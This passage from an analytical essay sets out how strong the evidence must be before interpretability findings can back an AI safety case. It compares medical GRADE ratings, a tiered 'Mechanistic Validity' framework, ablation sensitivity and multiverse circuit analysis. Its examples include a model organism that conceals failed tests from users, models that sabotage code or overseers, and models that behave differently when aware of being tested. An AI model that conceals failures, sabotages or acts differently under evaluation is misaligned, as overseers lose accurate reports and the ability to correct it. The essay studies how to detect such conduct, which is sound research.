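The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts, because a reader cannot assess a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu borrow the practice from econometrics, where authors state the assumptions behind a causal estimate and critics argue about them. They propose that authors:

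1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and would ask reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. Medical journals' experience with CONSORT suggests that this would require a knowledgeable reader who has time to make specific requests.

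### A disclosure for one claim

Suppose a developer has built a model organism that hides failed software tests from its users, and has found a feature, F, that seems to be responsible. The draft safety case reads "Feature F controls concealment". With invented results, a disclosure might begin:

- **Claim:** This is a causal claim at the level of intervention. Ablating F makes this model organism conceal failed tests less often.
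- **Strategy:** The team ablated F on 400 prompts that it had not used to find the feature. Concealment fell from 62% to 9%. When the team instead ablated each of 50 random features that were active about as often as F, concealment stayed between 58% and 64%.

The assumptions would follow:

| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating F does not damage the model in general | The score on ordinary coding tasks fell only from 71% to 70% | Concealment may have fallen because the model became less capable |
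| No other route leads to concealment | Against: the model still concealed failures on 36 prompts | A monitor that watches only F will miss some concealment |
| F is a stable feature | A close match appeared in three of five retrained dictionaries | The result may concern one direction in the activations, not a distinct "concealment feature" |
| The scoring recognises concealment | Human readers agreed with 94 of 100 sampled scores | Part of the fall may be a scoring error |
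| The deployed model conceals failures in the same way | None | The result gives no support to claims about the deployed model |

The 36 remaining cases might reflect another route to concealment or an incomplete ablation, but either way "controls" is too strong. The developer could instead write, "In one model organism, ablating F reduced concealment from 62% to 9%." The safety case would then list possible other routes and the lack of testing on the deployed model as unresolved defeaters.

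### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much a good feature label proves. They trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with random-weight copies of the models, which could not produce sensible text.

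A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then used the explanation to judge whether passages had the right words marked. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model tested, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

The scores were measuring something, because they fell almost to chance in a control that replaced each word with new random noise every time it appeared. In a random network, the same word still produces similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find one feature active on "small" and another active on "tasks", and a language model can easily explain both. These features reflect the input text, and training contributed nothing to them.

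Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something of value in a trained model, not that they find nothing. A developer who reports a "deception" feature should therefore give the label scores from a random copy of the model and say how many different words activate the feature, because a feature that responds only to the word "lie" will score well but detect very little deception.

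Probes have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model, and then trained a probe on it. The probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that used features to edit the model's knowledge, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. Interventional evidence therefore did not by itself distinguish trained autoencoders from partly random ones. However, one of the random versions was a generous baseline, because training could still move each feature some way from its random starting direction.

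Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the features that were active most often. A safety case like Anthropic's 2024 sketch needs to find rare features, because the features of high concern are almost never active in ordinary use.

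### Attention heads that failed to transfer

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether several kinds of evidence together are enough to say what a component does. It used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding clock times.

Quirke asked four questions about selected attention heads. Does removing a head impair performance on the task? Can a probe read task information from it? Does restoring the head's original activation after removal repair the damage? Does copying its activation into a different prompt also transfer the requested computation? Researchers who say that a head "performs addition" usually have evidence on the first three questions, but only the fourth tests that claim.

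One set of five heads in Qwen looked promising on clock times. Removing these heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other tasks. Probes could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing that head.

Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which made the addition answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control, the copied activation came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the subtraction prompt, and the addition answer became about 3.8 times as likely. The head was carrying general information about its prompt, and without the control Quirke could have wrongly reported that it carried information specific to addition.

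No head that received the full test passed all four parts, although the transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In one check of whether the method could detect a transfer at all, Quirke took a direction known to carry a task and added it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear. The success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The heads might therefore carry a computation that this method cannot move when the prompt conflicts with it, so Quirke does not claim that such a state is absent.

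A safety case that assigns a role to a component should report the four results separately. A developer who only needs to show that removing a head damages a dangerous capability does not need evidence of transfer. Transfer matters most when the developer plans to use the component to control behaviour in new situations.

### When it is enough that a method works

Some researchers would reply that a method needs no causal account if it works. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable task as a proxy for their real goal and judge methods by their results. The team does not think significant impact requires a near-complete understanding of a model.

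An experiment can show that a steering vector reduces cheating without showing what the vector represents, just as a trial can show that a drug helps without explaining why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations pragmatically, as tools for prediction and control, but still requires researchers to test them against random networks.

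Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test is informative only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail in use. They cite steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs and probes that fail when the data change. They argue that such methods may be good enough for exploration, but that a developer making a safety-critical decision has to ask when a method will stop working. A causal account can also fail in new conditions, because its assumptions may not hold there, but the developer knows which assumptions to check.

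A safety case can accept the pragmatic reply when someone can check each result independently. Google DeepMind's team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a feature leads investigators to a transcript in which a model sabotaged some code, the transcript is the evidence, and it hardly matters whether the feature's label was right. The reply is also reasonable when deployment inputs resemble the test inputs, the developer keeps measuring performance, and a failure does little harm. A probe that uses little compute and passes suspicious responses to a slower check could meet those conditions.

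The reply fails when the safety case relies on a method finding nothing, because nobody can observe that the method works. It is also inadequate if the deployed model differs from the ones tested or has a reason to evade detection. Google DeepMind's team considers interpretability "weak at being complete or precise" and has chosen goals that do not need highly confident explanations. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends interpretability as one part of a portfolio of safeguards.

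Whether a steering experiment relies on a causal assumption can depend on its result. Anthropic, for example, used steering to make Claude Opus 4.6 less aware of being tested. If a model misbehaves under such steering but not under random vectors, the developer has found a problem, even without a theory of how the model represents tests. But good behaviour is evidence of safety only if the vectors suppressed the test awareness that affects the model's behaviour. The safety case should state this identification assumption and report how the developer tested it.

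## Graded verdicts in medicine and interpretability

Even when researchers state their assumptions, readers have to decide how much to trust a finding. Medical reviewers record that judgement with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system from the early 2000s. Mechanistic Validity, a framework published online in 2026, applies a similar idea to claims about how neural networks work.

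### How GRADE works

Reviewers use GRADE to rate all the evidence on one outcome, such as a drug's effect on heart attacks, and not each study separately. *Protocol for the practice guideline for traditional Chinese medicine preventive treatment* gives the usual definitions of the four levels of certainty:

| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely to be close to the estimate |
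| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but may be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, as *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating:

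- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws in their design or conduct.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question.
- Imprecision: there are too few data for a firm estimate.
- Publication bias: unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. A set of small, industry-funded studies should raise this suspicion.

Reviewers lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one, according to the summary in *Potential benefits of music-based therapies on rehabilitation outcomes*. They can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if other differences between the groups would have hidden it.

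Suppose several good trials show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but few participants had heart attacks. Certainty might be high for blood pressure and moderate for heart attacks, because the heart attack estimate is imprecise. If the participants were also much younger than the patients doctors want to treat, both ratings would fall by a level.

Deciding whether to recommend the drug is a separate step. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that guideline panels take the certainty ratings and weigh the evidence across all outcomes. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise panels to consider what patients value, and generally to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate.

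### How well raters agree

The GRADE working group tested its system on ten research students and 15 of its own members (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013, *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*). The raters first judged the evidence for 16 outcomes by general impression, then graded it with GRADE. Reliability for two raters, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With four raters, it reached 0.84 among the students and 0.79 among the members. Pairs who discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating did no better. All the raters had completed two training exercises. They also all used GRADE second, so part of the improvement may have come from looking at the evidence twice.

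Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found less agreement when pairs of experienced reviewers graded the evidence in three systematic reviews. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, where kappa could not be calculated, the pair agreed 58% of the time. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* later summarized several such studies and reported fair to substantial agreement on the overall grade, depending partly on the raters' experience.

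Hartling's reviewers had the most trouble with precision, where kappa was about 0.2 in all three reviews. To judge whether an estimate is precise enough, a rater needs to know how large an effect would matter, and many areas of medicine have no agreed threshold. The reviewers were also unsure whether the usual sample-size rules applied to evidence of no effect. Anyone grading a claim that a model has no deceptive mechanism would face both problems.

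### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and convergence

GRADE starts from study design. Mechanistic Validity instead grades claims mainly by which tests the proposed mechanism has passed:

- Necessity: ablating the mechanism impairs the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: the mechanism still produces the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else.
- Specificity: ablating the mechanism impairs this behaviour much more than unrelated ones.
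- Convergence: methods with different assumptions identify the same mechanism.

Barez and colleagues express necessity and sufficiency as fractions of the model's normal performance. Necessity is the fraction lost when researchers ablate the mechanism, and sufficiency is the fraction that remains when only the mechanism is active. If a model scores 80 normally, 20 without the mechanism and 60 with only the mechanism, both are 75%.

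Sufficiency and necessity can differ completely. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits, each sufficient for the whole task. Neither is necessary, because the other can do the task without it. In a circuit with two consecutive steps, both steps are necessary, but neither is sufficient on its own.

Researchers also define "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a component is necessary for subject-verb agreement only if ablating it reduces performance to near zero. It is sufficient if intervening on it has about the same effect as changing the subject from singular to plural. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which an average over many patched prompts cannot establish. A safety case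 that describes a feature as "necessary" should therefore state which experiment supports that claim.

### The five tiers

Mechanistic Validity is a website with no named authors and apparently no accompanying paper. Its main outline is dated 16 May 2026. The site has about 27 criteria in five groups, which cover whether the claim is coherent, the measurements are trustworthy, the causal evidence is sound, the result generalises, and the description matches the evidence.

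Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out the minimum evidence for each tier. A claim must also meet the conditions for every tier below:

| Tier | Additional evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined mechanism, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Necessity, tested against random components of the same number; a large enough effect; a claim stated at a level that suits the evidence |
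| 3. Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency; specificity; replication across two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds; a confidence interval; a published reference point for the score |
| 4. Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions; measured overlap between the circuits they find; the same mechanism on two new sets of prompts or in two model sizes; three testable predictions, at least two of them confirmed by different methods |
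| 5. Validated (within scope) | A known function for every component; a new quantitative prediction that proved correct; tested limits; good coverage of typical inputs; a pass in all five groups of criteria |

A probe result stays at Proposed until someone intervenes on the model. At the other end of the scale, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* describes a one-layer network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers explained what every neuron did, correctly predicted a repeating pattern in the network's confidence, and found that the mechanism failed on multiplication, which was outside its claimed scope.

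Two other verdicts are outside the scale. A claim is Underdetermined if the evidence fits two or more explanations about equally well. For example, a circuit that completes documentation in Python code might track variable names or copy from a fixed position. A claim is Disconfirmed if a key prediction fails, if the result proves to be an artefact of the measurement, or if the proposed mechanism is not a distinct thing.

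Under the weakest-link rule, each group of criteria sets a ceiling on the verdict, and the claim gets the lowest one. Unreliable measurements keep a claim at Proposed, however good its other evidence. GRADE penalises multiple problems more heavily. Serious risk of bias and serious imprecision together lower the rating by two levels, whereas under the weakest-link rule a second equally bad weakness doesn't change the verdict.

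The verdict statement gives the tier, the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap before the next tier, and the scope of the claim. It also labels the kind of description, such as what a component does or what information it contains. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* lists the words authors may use for each kind of evidence. It allows "encodes" for claims about what activations represent, but Joshi and colleagues' coders treated the same word as a counterfactual claim. An author could therefore follow the first standard and appear to overclaim under the second.

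### How far anyone has tested the framework

The website Mechanistic Validity grades 13 published claims in its *Case Studies*. It rates two as Validated, one as Triangulated, seven as Causally suggestive and three as Proposed. Both Validated claims are about toy models, and the Triangulated claim is about induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The website assigned these grades itself, and no one else appears to have used the framework. There also appears to be no study of whether two raters would choose the same tier.

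Raters would probably disagree at first, because the instructions are inconsistent. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached Validated, and lists Mechanistically supported above Triangulated. The Python circuit is the main example of Underdetermined on one page and of Causally suggestive on another. The definitions use a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to compare years as an example of Mechanistically supported, but the case studies rate it only Causally suggestive. GRADE's working group wrote extensive guidance and trained its raters, but agreement still varied widely.

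### Grading the names circuit

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a good test because researchers have studied it so thoroughly. Applied to Wang and colleagues' study, the conditions for the first three tiers give these results:

| Tier | Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim, prediction and measurement | Named heads with specific roles, and a score for the circuit | Met |
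| 2 | Necessity | Disrupting important heads lowers the score | Met, but the random control is in doubt |
| 2 | Large effect | The circuit accounts for most of the model's score | Met |
| 2 | Suitable level of description | Interventions and the heads' weights both support the described steps | Met |
| 3 | Sufficiency | The circuit alone keeps 87% of the score under mean ablation | Met for that method |
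| 3 | Specificity | No systematic test on other tasks | Not tested |
| 3 | Replication | The circuit works with either order of the names | Partly met |
| 3 | Confidence interval | None for the 87% | Missing |
| 3 | Reference point | None for the 87% | Missing |

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives the verdict "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". The table supports "Causally suggestive", but adding "approaching Mechanistically supported" breaks the framework's rule against positions between tiers.

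The published grading also contains some doubtful evidence. It lists a baseline of random components for Wang and colleagues, but the baseline in their main text is a smaller circuit that they chose by hand. It also lists an 87% fall in performance when researchers ablate the circuit, but 87% is the share of performance that the circuit keeps on its own, which is evidence of sufficiency, not necessity. Finally, it reports that removing one name mover head lowers the model's score of 3.56 by about 1.2 points, or a third. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that removing all the name movers lowers it by only 5%.

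The grading omits some favourable evidence. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on altered prompts and found that it generalised well. This result helps with replication but does not fill the gap in specificity.

A corrected verdict statement might read:

- **Verdict:** Causally suggestive, for 26 attention heads that complete sentences with the name that appears only once.
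- **Strongest evidence:** The circuit alone keeps 87% of the model's score under mean ablation.
- **Weakest evidence:** Nobody has systematically tested whether ablating these heads also impairs other tasks.
- **Main gap:** Researchers need to ablate the circuit and a random set of 26 heads, measure the effect on this task and several others, and report confidence intervals.
- **Scope:** GPT-2 small, 15 sentence templates, attention heads only.

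### How the ablation method changes the score

To measure the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the activations of the other heads with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. In resample ablation, researchers instead copy in the activations from one such sentence. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much this and other choices matter. They identified six choices that define an ablation experiment and found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

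Mechanistic Validity repeatedly states that the circuit's score falls below 50% under resample ablation, citing Miller and colleagues, but the text of their paper contains no such number. They report that resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads, but not individual connections between heads. They also mention methods that give scores above 100% or below 0%, so their results support the broader point that the 87% depends on the method.

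Several other choices changed the score:

- Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections only at the word positions that the circuit leaves out, the median was well over 100%. They consider this the closest match to the original hypothesis.
- Ablating at every word position lowered the scores.
- Using more sentences to calculate the average activations raised them.
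- Sentences with the names in one order scored higher than those with the other.

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers average across prompts. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1.5. Adding the points first gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second, and found large differences between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% even if it behaves differently from the model on many prompts.

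In another task, where a model had to recall which of three sports a player was known for, the choice of replacement activations changed the result. Mean ablation of the entire model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the level of random guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to zero, because the new activations came from a player of a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues do not conclude that one ablation method is correct. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero tests whether the circuit accounts for both the model outputting a name at all and which name it outputs. Mean ablation preserves the model's tendency to output a name, so it tests only which name. Readers therefore need to know the ablation method to understand what a reported score measures.

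Whether the method changes the tier depends on which of the website's pages a rater uses. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* suggests a sufficiency threshold of 70% and has a short guide in which necessity and sufficiency are enough for tier 3:

| Rules | Circuit scores 87% | Circuit scores below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Short guide | Mechanistically supported | Causally suggestive |
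| Full conditions | Causally suggestive | Causally suggestive |

Under the full conditions, the missing specificity test and confidence interval are already enough to keep the circuit at tier 2. But those conditions require sufficiency under only one well-described ablation method, and researchers can meet the replication condition with different templates and seeds. Because of this loophole, the circuit could reach tier 3 despite a low resample score if it passed the missing tests. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* would be harder to satisfy because it requires at least two ablation variants.

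### What a grade does to partial evidence

Without a graded scale, a developer with an incomplete finding may be tempted either to leave it out of the safety case or to present it as established. A tier lets the developer include the finding without overstating it. *Verdict Anatomy* also requires a partial verdict to name the kinds of evidence nobody has addressed, to prevent "silent upgrading by selective citation". For example, the developer could describe the evidence for a feature's role in concealment as "Causally suggestive; specificity and generalisation untested".

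If someone shortens the verdict to "Causally suggestive" for an executive summary, readers lose the information they most need, because the importance of a gap depends on how the developer plans to use the finding. If the developer wants to remove a dangerous capability by ablating a component whose effect on other tasks is untested, the ablation could badly damage the model. For monitoring the component, that gap matters much less than the possibility that the model can produce the same behaviour by another route. Yet the framework requires a complete account of the mechanism only at tier 5, so a Triangulated mechanism could have passed every test below that tier and still have undiscovered backups.

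Requiring necessity at tier 2 creates a related problem. In Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical circuits, ablating one changes nothing, so a claim about that circuit would stay at Proposed even though the model uses it. If the circuits produce deception, this redundancy makes the behaviour harder to remove, yet the low tier might reassure a reader that the circuit is unimportant.

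A mechanism's grade also does not measure how well a safety claim is supported. The explanation of the network that does clock arithmetic is one of the best supported in the field, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether a chatbot will sabotage its overseers. A deception probe that caught 95% of lies on varied new data would be valuable as a monitor, but it would remain at Proposed without an intervention.

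To reduce confusion, medical reviewers who use the GRADE system rate the evidence for each outcome and keep the recommendation separate. A safety case could do the same, with one grade for the claim that a feature contributes to sabotage in a model organism and another for the claim that monitoring it will catch sabotage in the deployed model. The second grade would usually be lower because the evidence is less direct. Reviewers using GRADE are also suspicious of small, industry-funded studies, and the same suspicion applies when the only evidence comes from the company that wants to release the model.

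### Tiers and numerical scores

Mechanistic Validity deliberately produces no overall score, because a figure such as 0.73 would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Its *Design Principles* adds that two circuits with the same total can have different weaknesses, and that researchers could raise a total by collecting more of the kind of evidence they already have. To reach a higher tier, they have to collect the kind that is missing.

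The names circuit supports this position. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer. The simpler circuit scored within 3% of the full model, while the main circuit reached only 87% of the full model's score. But when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the simpler circuit matched the model much less well. Ranking the two circuits by the first score alone would have favored the worse explanation.

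Numbers preserve information that a tier discards and that a decision-maker may need. Circuits that score 71% and 99% both pass a 70% threshold, while one that scores 69% fails. A developer estimating the risk of missed sabotage needs a detection rate, and cannot put a tier such as "Causally suggestive" into a calculation like the one Barrett and colleagues use for a whole safety case. Numbers also make claims easier to check. Bugaud set numerical thresholds before testing, so readers could see which hypotheses failed.

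Tiers still require precise measurement, because many of their conditions contain a threshold. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the amount of data needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the distance between the circuit's true score and the threshold. If the threshold is 70%, establishing that a circuit passes takes about 32 times as much data when its true score is 73% as when it is 87%. Proving that no smaller circuit would do takes even more work, since researchers have to rule out every smaller circuit.

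Lan and colleagues sketch a compromise that converts their software's degrees of support into letter grades from A to E, but the letter alone doesn't show why a grade is low.

GRADE offers a simpler arrangement. Hartling and colleagues explain that a systematic review's summary table lists the estimated effect beside the certainty rating, so readers see both how large the effect seems to be and how far to trust it. An interpretability team could likewise report a circuit's score, confidence interval and ablation method beside its tier. The entry for the names circuit would be "87% under mean ablation, no confidence interval, Causally suggestive".

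## Whether a circuit explanation survives a change of analyst

The grade for the names circuit in GPT-2 small is based on one team's analysis. Another team could use the same model, task, and software, choose different but reasonable settings, and find a different circuit. Readers of a safety case usually see only one analysis, so they cannot tell what other analyses would have shown.

Researchers in other fields have measured this problem by having many analysts work on one question. *Multicurious* (2026), a guide to the subject, cites examples from sociology and neurocognitive psychology. A single team can do something similar with a multiverse analysis, running every defensible combination of analysis choices and reporting all the results. *Multicurious* warns that when a team reports only one combination, nobody corrects the statistics for the "invisible multiplicity" of other tests the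 team could have run.

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Mahale applied multiverse analysis to circuit discovery. Mahale asked whether a company could rely on a circuit in the documents that the EU AI Act requires.

### What Annex IV asks for

The Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to draw up technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine points the documentation must cover. The provider must describe the system's purpose, versions and hardware, and explain how it built the system, including the "general logic" of its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. It must also supply test procedures, metrics, and signed and dated test reports, and set out foreseeable risks, human oversight, and technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. The remaining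 points include risk management, later changes and monitoring after the system goes on the market.

Annex IV does not mention circuits or model internals. Mahale calls interpretability the obvious source of evidence about how a system reaches its decisions, but a provider could describe the system's general logic without it. The study therefore tests evidence that a provider might choose to submit but that the Act does not require. The Commission could later require it, since Article 11 allows the Commission to amend Annex IV as technology progresses.

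Glassbox, a toolkit Mahale wrote as a master's student, already finds a circuit and drafts the Annex IV text from it. One example in its documentation ends with the status "COMPLIANT", but its legal notices describe the output as a drafting aid, not a guarantee of compliance. They also warn that the toolkit's letter grades for explainability rest on a single test prompt. Mahale lists the process as patent-pending, so the study's negative result does not obviously serve his interests.

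### Seven choices and a fixed rule

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the names task, and varied seven analytic choices, including the metric, the ablation method and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. The options made 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Mahale registered the plan in a timestamped public repository before the main run.

A threshold rule, also fixed in advance, set the size of each circuit, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges (connections between components). Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit that Mahale could turn into a claim.

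Published code then converted each circuit into a structured statement for an Annex IV file, covering properties such as the band of layers it occupied and whether it was small or large. The code always gives the same circuit the same statement, so differences between statements cannot come from people describing the same circuit in different words.

Mahale measured disagreement in two ways. The modal share is the fraction of analyses that produce the commonest statement. The flip rate is the fraction of all pairs of analyses that produce different statements. Suppose ten analyses give these results:

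| Statement | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Late layers, small circuit | 4 |
| Late layers, large circuit | 3 |
| Middle layers, small circuit | 2 |
| Middle layers, large circuit | 1 |

The modal share is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Ten analyses make 45 pairs. Six agree on the first statement, three on the second and one on the third. The other 35 disagree, so the flip rate is 35/45, or 78%.

Mahale's results were close to this invented example. The modal share was 41.1% and the flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%), so two analysts who each picked one of the successful specifications at random would file different statements almost three times out of four.

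### Metric and circuit size

The metric mattered more than any of the other six choices, but restricting the comparison to analyses that used the same metric lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%, because the other choices still varied. A regulator that required a single metric would therefore remove less than a fifth of the disagreement.

Circuit size had a larger effect, although analysts didn't choose it directly; it resulted from the threshold rule and the other settings. Since the filed statement includes a size class, a very small circuit and a very large one get different statements even if they lie in the same layers. In about four fifths of all pairs, the circuits differed in size, and about 85% of those pairs disagreed. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was only 27%. Mahale also removed size from the statement while holding circuit size fixed, and the flip rate was 27.1%,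 still above the threshold set in advance.

The average of 27% combines very different results. Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same size:

| Edges in circuit | Analyses | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
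| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

For circuits with up to 2,000 edges, between a third and three fifths of pairs disagreed, even when both circuits were the same size. Average disagreement is low mainly because all 2,067 of the largest circuits produced the same statement.

Discovered circuits of up to 200 edges were more consistent than random ones, which is evidence that the discovery methods were detecting something about the model. Over all pairs of equal size, the flip rate was 27% for discovered circuits and about 42% for random ones. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits were more consistent, probably because a large random sample of edges spreads through the network in much the same way every time. Their consistency therefore does not make them better explanations. At 5,000 edges and above, any circuit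 gets the same statement, discovered or random, so perfect agreement at those sizes is not evidence about how the model works.

### A five-step filing rule

Mahale concludes that a provider should have to measure how much its claim depends on the analyst's choices, and proposes this procedure:

1. List the analytic choices and the options for each that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for every option.
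2. Publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim. It must be deterministic, which rules out a language model.
3. Run the specifications and calculate the modal share and the flip rate.
4. File the claim only if the modal share is at least 1 − *α*, where *α* is the tolerance for disagreement.
5. Report both figures, the share of analyses discarded under each option, and separate results for any groups that an average combines.

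With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of analyses would have to support the filed statement. Two randomly chosen analyses could still disagree almost 10% of the time. The names circuit would pass only if the regulator set the tolerance at 59% or higher.

A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analytic choices are correct, but the provider would have more work to do. Mahale's grid took 1,320 runs on a model with 124 million parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, 1,320 circuits would take about 13,000 GPU-hours, and a frontier model would need far more. Faster methods exist, but they are approximations.

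AI agents could do much of the work. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes how they could make multiverse analysis routine in data science. It also reports that people can steer the agents' conclusions, and recommends disclosing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

Publishing the code would help readers catch mistakes. Glassbox bases its grades on the harmonic mean of two scores for a circuit, which its documentation lists as 1.00 and 0.22 for the names circuit. The harmonic mean of those scores is 0.36, but the documentation reports 0.64.

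The rule has a serious gap, because a provider can pass by making its claim vague. Mahale's circuits with 10,000 edges had a modal share of 100%, so the statement they produced would satisfy any tolerance. But random circuits produced the same statement. A sixth step could require the provider to run random circuits of equal size through the same code and show that they usually produce a different claim.

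A provider could also fill the grid with near-copies of a favourable analysis. In the example with ten analyses, four gave the most common statement. Repeating each of those four with five new seeds would add 20 analyses. If all 20 gave that statement too, the modal share would rise from 40% to 80% and the flip rate would fall from 78% to 36%. Citations for each option would not prevent this, since any number of seeds is defensible. To avoid the problem, the provider could give each choice equal weight, or report how the result varies with each choice separately.

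### Discarded analyses and the missing replication

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no claim. Mahale did not repair any that failed, which avoids tuning the results, but the failures were uneven and left some metrics better represented than others. The 73.2% therefore describes this mix of surviving analyses. Counting the failed specifications, only about 20% supported the most common statement.

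Some failures came from the software. One of the seven discovery objectives in its documentation did not run on the software's standard task. The software also lacked another defensible ablation method, so Mahale never tested it. He therefore describes the measured flip rate as a lower bound, but that does not follow, because adding options can lower the rate if their results agree with the most common statement.

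The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale notes that larger models have more components, and that it is unclear whether this would raise or lower the flip rate. The study measures the stability of circuits made of edges between components, not of deception probes or sparse autoencoder features.

Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family that can do the same task. It would use the same choices with three seeds instead of five. Mahale committed to the criteria for success and failure in advance and promised to publish the result either way, but does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. A second task has been designed but not yet run.

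### Many circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can contain different edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best evidence for this objection. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and must answer D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group, and extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions from each of five Pythia models.

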